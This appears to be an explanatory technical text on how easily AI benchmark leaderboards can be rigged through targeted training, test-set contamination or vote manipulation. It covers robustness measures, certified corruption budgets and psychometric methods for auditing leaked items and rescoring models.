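Many leaderboards combine scores from several tasks, so a developer can try to raise a model's rank by training on the tasks where it is weakest. In *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026) use social choice theory, the study of voting rules, and treat each task as a voter that ranks the models. Their measure, instance-level robustness, is the smallest number of tasks a developer must train on to bring a given model to first place, alone or tied.

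When the leaderboard ranks models by their mean score, the best strategy is to start with the tasks that offer the largest gains. Let m be the number of tasks, D the distance between the target model's mean score and the leader's, and G₁, G₂ and so on the largest possible gains on each task, in decreasing order. The robustness is

the smallest k for which G₁ + G₂ + … + Gₖ ≥ m × D

For example, suppose a model's average score on 57 tasks is two points below the leader's. It needs a total gain of 57 × 0.02 = 1.14 to close the gap. If its two lowest scores are 0.40 and 0.45, perfect scores on those tasks would add 0.60 + 0.55 = 1.15, so training on those two tasks is enough. The same formula gives the item count in the 200-item example if each item is treated as a task and each failed item offers a gain of 1.

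The researchers compared the mean with three other ranking rules:

- The median rule ranks models by their median score across tasks.
- Under pairwise majority, the top model must do at least as well as each rival on at least half of the tasks.
- The mean win rate is the share of models that a model equals or beats on a task, averaged over the tasks.

For the mean win rate and pairwise majority, the chosen tasks must be enough for a model to overtake every rival at once. Gordienko and colleagues wrote this as an integer program, an optimisation problem in which each task is either chosen or left out.

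They applied the four rules to two sets of published results. One covered 22 models on the 57 subjects of MMLU, from the HELM evaluation project. The other covered 4,507 models on the 24 reasoning tasks of BIG-Bench Hard, from Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard. They treated each model in turn as the target and set its score to 100% on every task its developer was assumed to have trained on. The table gives the median number of tasks needed to reach the top and the share of models that could get there with at most five.

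| Ranking rule | MMLU: tasks needed | BIG-Bench Hard: tasks needed | MMLU: top with at most five tasks | BIG-Bench Hard: top with at most five tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 16 (28%) | 13 (54%) | 14% | 0.98% |
| Median | 23 (40%) | 12 (50%) | 9% | 1.04% |
| Pairwise majority | 29 (51%) | 12 (50%) | 5% | 0.33% |
| Mean win rate | 44.5 (78%) | 22 (92%) | 5% | 0.49% |

The rows for the median and pairwise majority again show the limit of one half. A model with perfect scores on 29 of MMLU's 57 subjects has a median of 100% and at least equals every rival on a majority of subjects. Under either rule, no model needs more than 29 subjects on MMLU or 12 tasks on BIG-Bench Hard. Three of the four figures in those rows equal these maximums. On BIG-Bench Hard, at least half of the models therefore did not reach the best rival's median score on any task.

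The mean win rate has no such ceiling. A mid-ranked model beats about half the other models on a typical task, so a perfect score on that task raises its win rate there from about 0.5 to 1. If the leader already beats nearly every model on most tasks, the mid-ranked model must come first on almost all tasks to catch up. A large improvement on one task also raises the win rate no more than narrowly passing the best rival does, whereas every extra point raises a mean score.

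The medians describe a model in the middle of the table, which is usually a long way from first place. The columns for five tasks are more informative about close contenders. The leader counts as a success because it needs no training, so a value of 5% on MMLU, or one model out of 22, means that no other model could reach the top with five subjects. This is the result under the mean win rate and pairwise majority. One other model could reach the top under the median, and two could under the mean. These counts are very small, and the 95% interval for the mean runs from 0% to 32%.

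On BIG-Bench Hard, many entries are variants of the same model. The researchers repeated the analysis with only the best model from each of 718 accounts, and the medians barely changed. The mean win rate was still the hardest rule to manipulate after they adjusted for how much room each model had to improve.

Gordienko and colleagues also proved that finding the set of tasks that takes the least effort to train on is NP-hard when models are ranked by mean win rate and none tie on a task. No known algorithm solves every large case quickly. This difficulty offers little protection in practice, since standard software found exact solutions for both leaderboards.

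The analysis assumes that training on a task produces a perfect score on it and never harms performance elsewhere. In practice, leaked data may help only partly and can make a model worse at other tasks, so a real developer would probably need to train on more tasks than the table lists. The analysis also assumes that training on one task doesn't improve scores on others. Where gains spread to related tasks, fewer would be enough.

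A percentage of tasks also differs from a percentage of items, because a task in MMLU is a whole subject with at least 100 questions. If all subjects had the same number of questions, the mean of the subject scores would equal plain accuracy. A developer could then close a two-point gap by training on about 2% of the questions, all chosen from those the model gets wrong, even if they came from many subjects.

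Changing the ranking rule also has drawbacks. The mean win rate depends on which models are on the leaderboard, so adding or removing one can change the order of two others. Partly for this reason, HELM used mean scores for a new leaderboard in 2025. Pairwise majority avoids that problem, but it can produce a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Neither data set had a cycle at the top.

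### One contaminated benchmark in an index of five

Soofi S, a German consortium's model, shows how much one contaminated benchmark can add to a combined score. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (Droste, Fitzek and colleagues, 2026) rates the model on a Capability Index with five equally weighted parts: code, the mathematics benchmark GSM8K, GPQA Diamond, an English aggregate and a German aggregate. The index divides each part by the best score among the plotted models.

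Shortly after the release of Soofi S in July 2026, people examining its published training data found reworded GPQA questions, in English and in machine-translated German. The consortium had meant to include only the training portions of 25 standard benchmarks. But GPQA has no separate training portion, and its test questions carry the default label "train" (The Decoder, *German AI consortium releases Soofi S, an open 30B model*, 2026). The data pipeline selected questions by label, so it included the test questions.

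Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano is a useful comparison because it has the same architecture as Soofi S. The Decoder reported that Soofi S was 9.6 points ahead on GPQA Diamond, or about 19 of the 198 questions. The next table estimates how much each part contributed to the index lead. The code score is the mean of the English benchmarks HumanEval and MBPP, and the aggregates are the consortium's recalculated ones, which exclude GPQA.

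| Part of the index | Soofi S | Nemotron 3 Nano | Lead as a share of the best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 72.0 | 69.9 | 3.0% |
| GSM8K | 86.1 | 86.5 | −0.5% |
| English aggregate | 77.3 | 76.7 | 0.7% |
| German aggregate | 85.3 | 80.7 | 5.3% |
| GPQA Diamond | 43.4 | 33.8 | 16% to 22% |

The figure for GPQA Diamond is 22% if Soofi S had the best score among the plotted models, and 16% if another model had the best score, 60. GPQA Diamond, which is one fifth of the index, therefore made up between 65% and 72% of the lead. Without it, the lead shrinks from about five or six index points to about two. The original English and German aggregates had also included GPQA, so the contaminated benchmark counted more than once.

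Soofi S stayed ahead of Nemotron 3 Nano without GPQA, and the consortium found that the other rankings in its report did not change either. The contamination only inflated Soofi S's lead, because it was also ahead on three of the other four parts. But the GPQA lead added three to four index points. If the leak produced all of that lead, it would have been enough to put Soofi S ahead of a model that was really two points better.

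No one knows how much of the lead came from the leak. Late in training, the model's score on GPQA Diamond rose from 32.3 to 43.4, with no jump when the contaminated data was added. Droste and colleagues point out that the rise was no larger than the gains on some other benchmarks, which is why routine monitoring missed the leak. They have since removed GPQA from the evaluation and now check training data for word sequences that overlap with any benchmark they use, although such filters often miss reworded questions.

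### Rankings built from votes

Other leaderboards have no fixed questions. On Chatbot Arena, people compare the answers of two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A Bradley–Terry model turns the votes into strength scores, with the logit of the probability that one model beats another equal to the difference between their scores. This is the same form as the Rasch model, with the opponent's strength in place of the item's difficulty.

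Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, searched for the fewest votes they could change to replace the top model. They estimated how much each vote affected the gap between two models, changed the most influential votes, and refitted the scores. In a set of 57,477 Arena votes on 64 models, reversing three votes or removing five was enough. In MT-Bench, a smaller data set, 46 of the 3,355 votes (1.4%) had to be reversed.

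The researchers knew every vote and picked the most damaging ones. When they changed votes at random, the overall ranking barely changed. A change of leader after three votes also suggests that the top two models were almost tied. Oyarhoseini and colleagues also tried a stricter criterion, which required that the two models' confidence intervals not overlap after the swap. Meeting it took 13 times as many changes on average.

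### Certifying how much corruption a lead can survive

Searching for damaging votes can show that a ranking is fragile, but not that it is safe. In *Certified Corruption Budgets*, Khosravi and Huo (2026) provide a guarantee for a claim that one model is better than another. They calculate a number of corrupted records that the claim can withstand, where a record is one comparison between the two models, such as a vote or their results on a single test item. With 95% confidence, either the claim is true or more than that number of records were corrupt.

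The calculation works like a series of bets. A gambler starts with one unit and bets part of it on the leading model at every record. If the stake is, for example, a tenth of the gambler's current money, a win multiplies that money by 1.1, a loss multiplies it by 0.9, and a tie leaves it unchanged. If the model has no real advantage and the records are genuine, the money has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 units. Reaching 20 is therefore good evidence that the model is better.

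Suppose the model wins 600 of 1,000 votes. The gambler then has about 3.4 million units. Each forged win multiplied the money by at most 1.1, so dividing by 1.1 for each of 126 forged votes still leaves more than 20 units. The lead therefore withstands 126 forged votes. Turning a loss into a win multiplies the money by 1.1/0.9, or about 1.22, so the lead withstands only 60 reversed votes. Creating this lead between two equal models that split their genuine votes evenly would take 200 forged or 100 reversed votes. The certified numbers, 126 and 60, are lower because part of the lead could also be luck.

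Khosravi and Huo run 14 bets of different sizes side by side and combine the results. On 1.8 million Arena votes, the order of clearly separated pairs of models withstood about 1,300 to 2,000 forged votes, or half as many reversed ones. The order of the closest of the four pairs they followed withstood about 200 forged votes. When they made claims about all pairs of models at once, they could not certify either order for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

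The method can also account for one kind of gaming, where a developer tests many private variants and publishes the best. If a developer had tried 27 variants, a claim about the winner would withstand about 35 fewer forged records at the bet size in the example.

For leaked benchmark items, Khosravi and Huo used the stricter calculation for reversed records, because a developer may know every item in advance and choose which to train on. They examined MMLU-Pro, GPQA, SWE-bench Verified and two other benchmarks, and again made claims about all pairs at once. They could not certify the order of the top two models on any of the five benchmarks, and no claim about the top five models withstood more than seven contaminated items.

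These counts probably understate how many leaks a ranking can tolerate. A leak to one model changes only that model's answer, which turns a loss into a tie or a tie into a win. The calculation allows for a loss becoming a win, which is twice as large a change. But a claim can also fail because the benchmark has too few items to establish a small lead. In the 200-item example, the best case for A is that it solves everything B solves and four more items, which gives the gambler four wins and 196 ties. Even by doubling the money at every win, the gambler would end with 16 units, short of the 20 needed to certify A's lead even assuming no leaks.

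## Rescoring the models without the flagged items

Shifts in opposite directions can cancel, so an evaluator should measure the combined effect of the flagged items on the test result before rescoring any models. Psychometricians call this combined effect of DIF *differential test functioning*.

### Do the flags change the group comparison?

Halpin measures differential test functioning as the gap between two estimates of the groups' difference in average ability:

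Δ = plain mean − robust estimate

In the ten-item benchmark, Δ is 0.95 − 0.50 = 0.45, in standard deviations of ability if both groups have the same spread.

The null hypothesis is that Δ is zero. The test divides the estimated Δ by its standard error, whose square is

Σᵢ Σⱼ (1/m − vᵢ)(1/m − vⱼ) cov(Yᵢ, Yⱼ)

Here m is the number of items, and v is how far the robust estimate moves when an item's Y rises by one unit. v is zero for an item far beyond the cutoff. If the errors are independent, the standard error in the ten-item example is about 0.04, so Δ is about ten standard errors from zero.

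A Δ of zero can mean that no item has DIF or that the shifts cancel. It can also mean that both estimates are wrong by the same amount, for example when a leak helps the exposed models equally on every item.

Leaks to the exposed group should make Δ positive, so a clearly negative Δ is a sign that the procedure may have treated the leaked items as the clean ones. In the version of the example with six leaked items, the plain mean is 1.40 and the robust estimate is 2.00, so Δ is −0.60.

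Halpin simulated tests of 20 items in which up to half the items favoured one group by half a standard deviation. The next table gives results for 500 respondents per group. The conventional method flags items with likelihood ratio tests and averages the rest. Power is the share of simulated data sets in which a method detected a non-zero Δ.

| Items with DIF | Bias, all items | Bias, conventional | Bias, robust | Power, conventional | Power, robust |
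|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 95% | 82% |
| 7 | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.03 | 90% | 93% |
| 9 | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.13 | 67% | 94% |
| 10 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.23 | 64% | 93% |

Robust scaling had the smaller bias, but its estimates varied more from one data set to the next. When half the items were affected, the estimates split into two clusters, one around the true value and one around the wrong value. Halpin considers the high power in that case an artefact of the design, because both clusters were equally far from the plain mean.

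When no item had DIF, the robust test gave a false alarm in 6% to 7% of data sets, close to the intended 5%. Halpin recommends the conventional method when fewer than about a quarter of the items have DIF, and robust scaling when more items do and each group has about 350 respondents. With 200 respondents per group and five affected items, the robust test's power was only 39%. Public AI data sets rarely include even 200 models per group, so an evaluator should report Δ with a confidence interval and not treat a non-significant result as reassurance.

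Δ can be small even when many items are flagged. Halpin analysed the answers of 360 women and 371 men to the Force Concept Inventory, a 30-item physics test. Twelve items had DIF at the 5% level, eight favouring men and four favouring women. The estimated gap between men and women fell only from 1.00 to 0.88 standard deviations. Twelve leaked items would probably have changed the estimate more, because nearly all would have favoured the exposed group.

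The best way to compute the interval is less settled. *Halpin's differential test functioning via robust linking* (Robitzsch, 2026) compared the bisquare with the L0 loss, which counts the items that deviate, regardless of how much. The L0 loss gave less biased group means under several conditions, but the bisquare estimated Δ more precisely. The best intervals came from a parametric bootstrap, which simulates new answers from the fitted model and repeats the whole calculation on each set. For a related family of robust methods, *Assessing standard error estimation approaches for robust mean-geometric mean linking* (2025) found that intervals from the delta method, which Halpin's test uses, contained the true value far more often than intended, which means they are too wide and could hide a real effect.

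### Scoring individual models

The scaling parameter only places one group's scale on the other's, so the evaluator must still estimate each model's ability from the retained items to rank individual models. An exposed model's ability x then converts to μ + σx, which equals σ × (θ + x), on the reference scale.

Suppose σ is 1 and the retained items give an exposed model an x of 0.2. With the robust θ of 0.50, its ability on the reference scale is 0.70, below a reference model's 0.90. With the plain mean of 0.95, its ability would be 1.15, and it would appear to be ahead of the reference model.

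There are four main ways to treat the flagged items in these scores.

| Treatment | Precision | Coverage of the subject | Comparability with older scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop for every model | Falls for every model | Shrinks where flags are concentrated | Requires older models' answers to each item |
| Drop for exposed models and link through IRT | Falls only for exposed models | Shrinks only for exposed models | Reference models can keep their scores |
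| Down-weight | Falls less than with dropping | Shrinks less than with dropping | Changes whenever the weights change |
| Replace | Can be restored | Can be restored | Requires models that have answered old and new items |

The precision lost by removing flagged items depends on which items are removed. In the 2PL, the standard error of a model's ability is about 1/√Σ a²p(1 − p), where a is an item's discrimination and p is the model's chance of solving it. With 200 items that all have a discrimination of 1 and a 50% chance of success, the standard error is 0.14, and dropping 60 of them raises it to 0.17. If those 60 items had a discrimination of 2, dropping them would raise it from 0.10 to 0.17, because items with higher discrimination carry more information.

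Dropping items only for exposed models makes raw percentages misleading. Suppose two equally able models take a benchmark with 180 ordinary items and 20 hard ones, and the hard items leaked to one of them. Without the leak, each model would solve 70% of the ordinary items and 30% of the hard ones. If the evaluator drops the hard items only for the exposed model, the exposed model scores 70% and the other scores 66%. An IRT ability estimate accounts for the difficulty of the items each model is scored on, so the two models get equal estimates.

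The evaluator can convert that ability back into a percentage score by using the reference group's item parameters to predict how many of the dropped items the model would have solved without the leak. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar use of IRT in tinyBenchmarks, which estimates performance on a full benchmark from a small selection of its items. In a leak audit, the accuracy of the prediction depends on the assumption that the reference models were clean.

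If the flagged items are concentrated in one subject, dropping them also changes what the benchmark measures. In their study of near-tied models, described below, Zheng and Yang correct for this by dividing the items into cells by subject and difficulty, then multiplying each retained item's weight by the ratio of original to retained items in its cell. If 20 of 40 easy geometry items remain, each counts twice. This preserves the subject's share of the score, but the score depends more heavily on fewer items, and weighting can't compensate for a cell that has lost all its items.

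Down-weighting flagged items avoids a sharp cutoff between items that count fully and items that don't count at all. The bisquare weights could be used for this, but they are designed to protect the common scale. They also depend on sampling error and on which groups the evaluator compared, so adding a few models could change every model's score.

Another option is to keep every item and model the unwanted effect. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* does this for effects linked to the answers in BIG-Bench Hard. It scores 1,348 models on the same 5,761 items with and without each model's average answer effect. An evaluator could subtract an estimated leak effect in the same way, but any error in the leak model would directly affect the scores.

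Replacing flagged items takes the most work of any treatment, because existing items are poor substitutes for one another. Zheng and Yang looked for pairs of low-DIF and other items within the same cell that differed by at most 0.5 logits in easiness and in their estimated pattern of required abilities. On MMLU, MMLU-Pro (a harder version) and BIG-Bench Hard, less than 0.3% of the low-DIF items' scoring weight had such a match. Matching on a single ability would be easier, but an evaluator will probably have to write new questions.

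The new questions must then be placed on the old scale. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) keeps a calibrated set of anchor items that newly generated items can be linked to. Models that answer both old and new items can also provide the link. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) calibrates large benchmarks in 6 to 50 separate parts and joins them through the 3,467 to 4,680 models that answered every part. In a leak audit, the linking models should not have been exposed to the old items, because an exposed model would do better on those than on the new ones, making the new items look too hard.

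Each time a benchmark changes, its scores need to be linked to the earlier scale again. *Bayesian Consensus Calibration of Continuously Evolving IRT Item Banks* (2026) fits each period separately and then chooses the conversion that brings the anchor items' curves closest together. Items with more responses count more in the conversion, so a leaked item with many responses could distort it badly. The evaluator should remove flagged items from the anchors before computing the conversion.

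### How many close rankings hold

The best evidence on how rescoring affects AI rankings comes from Zheng and Yang (September 2026), who rescored models on the half of the items with the least DIF between model families. To keep the choice of items separate from the scoring, they split the models in half by owner (the account that uploaded them) and scored each half on items chosen using the other.

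Zheng and Yang adjusted for ability in 8 to 128 dimensions, depending on the benchmark and the half, and measured an item's DIF as the difference between the families it favoured most and least. They compared the resulting rankings with those from 1,000 random selections of the same size from the same cells.

The rankings changed little overall, and between 95.8% and 97.5% of all pairs of models from different families kept their order. The table covers only pairs of models that have different owners, belong to different families, and originally scored within one percentage point of each other.

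| Benchmark | Close pairs | Order held on low-DIF items | Order held on random items (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 308 | 52.9% | 81.5% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 2,226 | 57.9% | 74.8% |
| MMLU | 3,235 | 59.3% | 83.7% |
| HellaSwag | 4,533 | 69.1% | 88.6% |
| WinoGrande | 5,574 | 66.2% | 65.3% |

On MMLU-Pro, the original order of two close models predicted their order on items with low differential item functioning (DIF) barely better than a coin toss. Shortening the test explains only part of such reordering, except on WinoGrande, a test of resolving ambiguous pronouns, where random selections of items disrupted the order just as much.

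On the first four benchmarks, close pairs within the same family also changed order about ten percentage points more often than on random items, so family differences do not fully explain the effect either. No family gained consistently across the benchmarks. The size of the effect also depends on the ability adjustment. With a different adjustment, the excess over random selections on the first four benchmarks fell from 17–29 percentage points to 7–23.

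Zheng and Yang warn that their results do not justify removing the other items. A leak audit would normally drop fewer items than this, so it should change fewer rankings. But if a model leads by less than one point, evaluators should check that it still leads after a reasonable change of items.

### Flagging and scoring with the same answers

If the evaluator uses the same answers to choose the items and to score the models, chance can bias the result. Suppose a benchmark has no leaks, the groups are equally able, and each item's shift has a standard error of 0.2 logits. The evaluator drops the 10% of items that look most favourable to the exposed models. Those items look favourable only by luck, but removing them lowers the exposed group's average by about 0.04 logits. Dropping only the 2.5% beyond the usual cutoff lowers it by about 0.01 logits.

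*Excess Separability* describes the same problem for scores that measure how well a model seems to remember each item. A simple estimate of inflation is the model's accuracy on the items it seems to remember best minus its accuracy on those it seems to remember least. This difference will be positive even without contamination if the evaluator measures accuracy on the same items used to fit the memory score. The paper therefore measures accuracy on held-out items. It also matches the two sets on difficulty, because easy items may be more common online.

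Sample splitting limits the problem in a DIF audit. The evaluator flags items with one half of the models, scores the other half on the retained items, and then swaps the halves. Luck in the answers used for flagging no longer favours or harms the models being scored. Related models must stay in the same half, so Zheng and Yang split by owner, although different owners can still upload variants of the same base model.

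Splitting the models makes the test less sensitive. Halving the number of models raises an item's standard error from 0.20 to 0.28, so the smallest leak that the test detects 80% of the time grows from 0.56 to 0.79 logits. If only one developer's models were exposed, a split by developer is impossible. The evaluator can then drop only items whose flags are supported by a web search or another outside check, because that evidence does not come from the scored answers.

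Splitting leaves some uncertainty about which items to drop. In Halpin's physics example, the conventional method treated the choice of items as known in advance and gave Δ a standard error of 0.031, compared with 0.045 for robust scaling.

### What an audit report should state

Readers need enough information to judge both the flags and the new scores. The ten-item benchmark shows what the statistical part of a report might contain.

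| Item in the report | Ten-item example |
|---|---|
| Groups, and the evidence for sorting models into them | Exposed and reference models, with sources for their exposure |
| Number of models, and how many are independent | About 240 independent models per group |
| Standard error of the item values | 0.2 |
| Share of items flagged, and direction | 30%, all easier for exposed models |
| Minima of the objective R | 3.5 at θ = 0.50, with a rival of 7.4 at θ = 2.00 |
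| Group difference with all items and with the robust estimate | 0.95 and 0.50, so Δ = 0.45 (standard error 0.04) |
| Further leaks that would make the scale ambiguous | Two, if they match the existing ones |

The report should also give every model's score before and after rescoring, the rule for dropping items, and whether the flags are based on responses from the same models being scored.

For each ranking claim, the report should state how many more bad items would overturn it. Suppose an audit of 200 items correctly drops 20 leaked ones, and an exposed model then solves 130 of the remaining 180 while a reference model solves 124. Seven missed leaks would be enough to put the exposed model wrongly ahead if it could solve those items only because they had leaked. If each leak raised its chance of success by only 15 percentage points, about 47 missed leaks would be needed.

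The evaluator can compare these numbers with the number of leaks the test probably missed. If the test detects 80% of leaks and found 20, there were about 25, so about five remain. Even in the worst case, the exposed model would still lead after accounting for five missed leaks. However, a lead of six items out of 180 is within sampling error, so the report should not claim that the exposed model is better.
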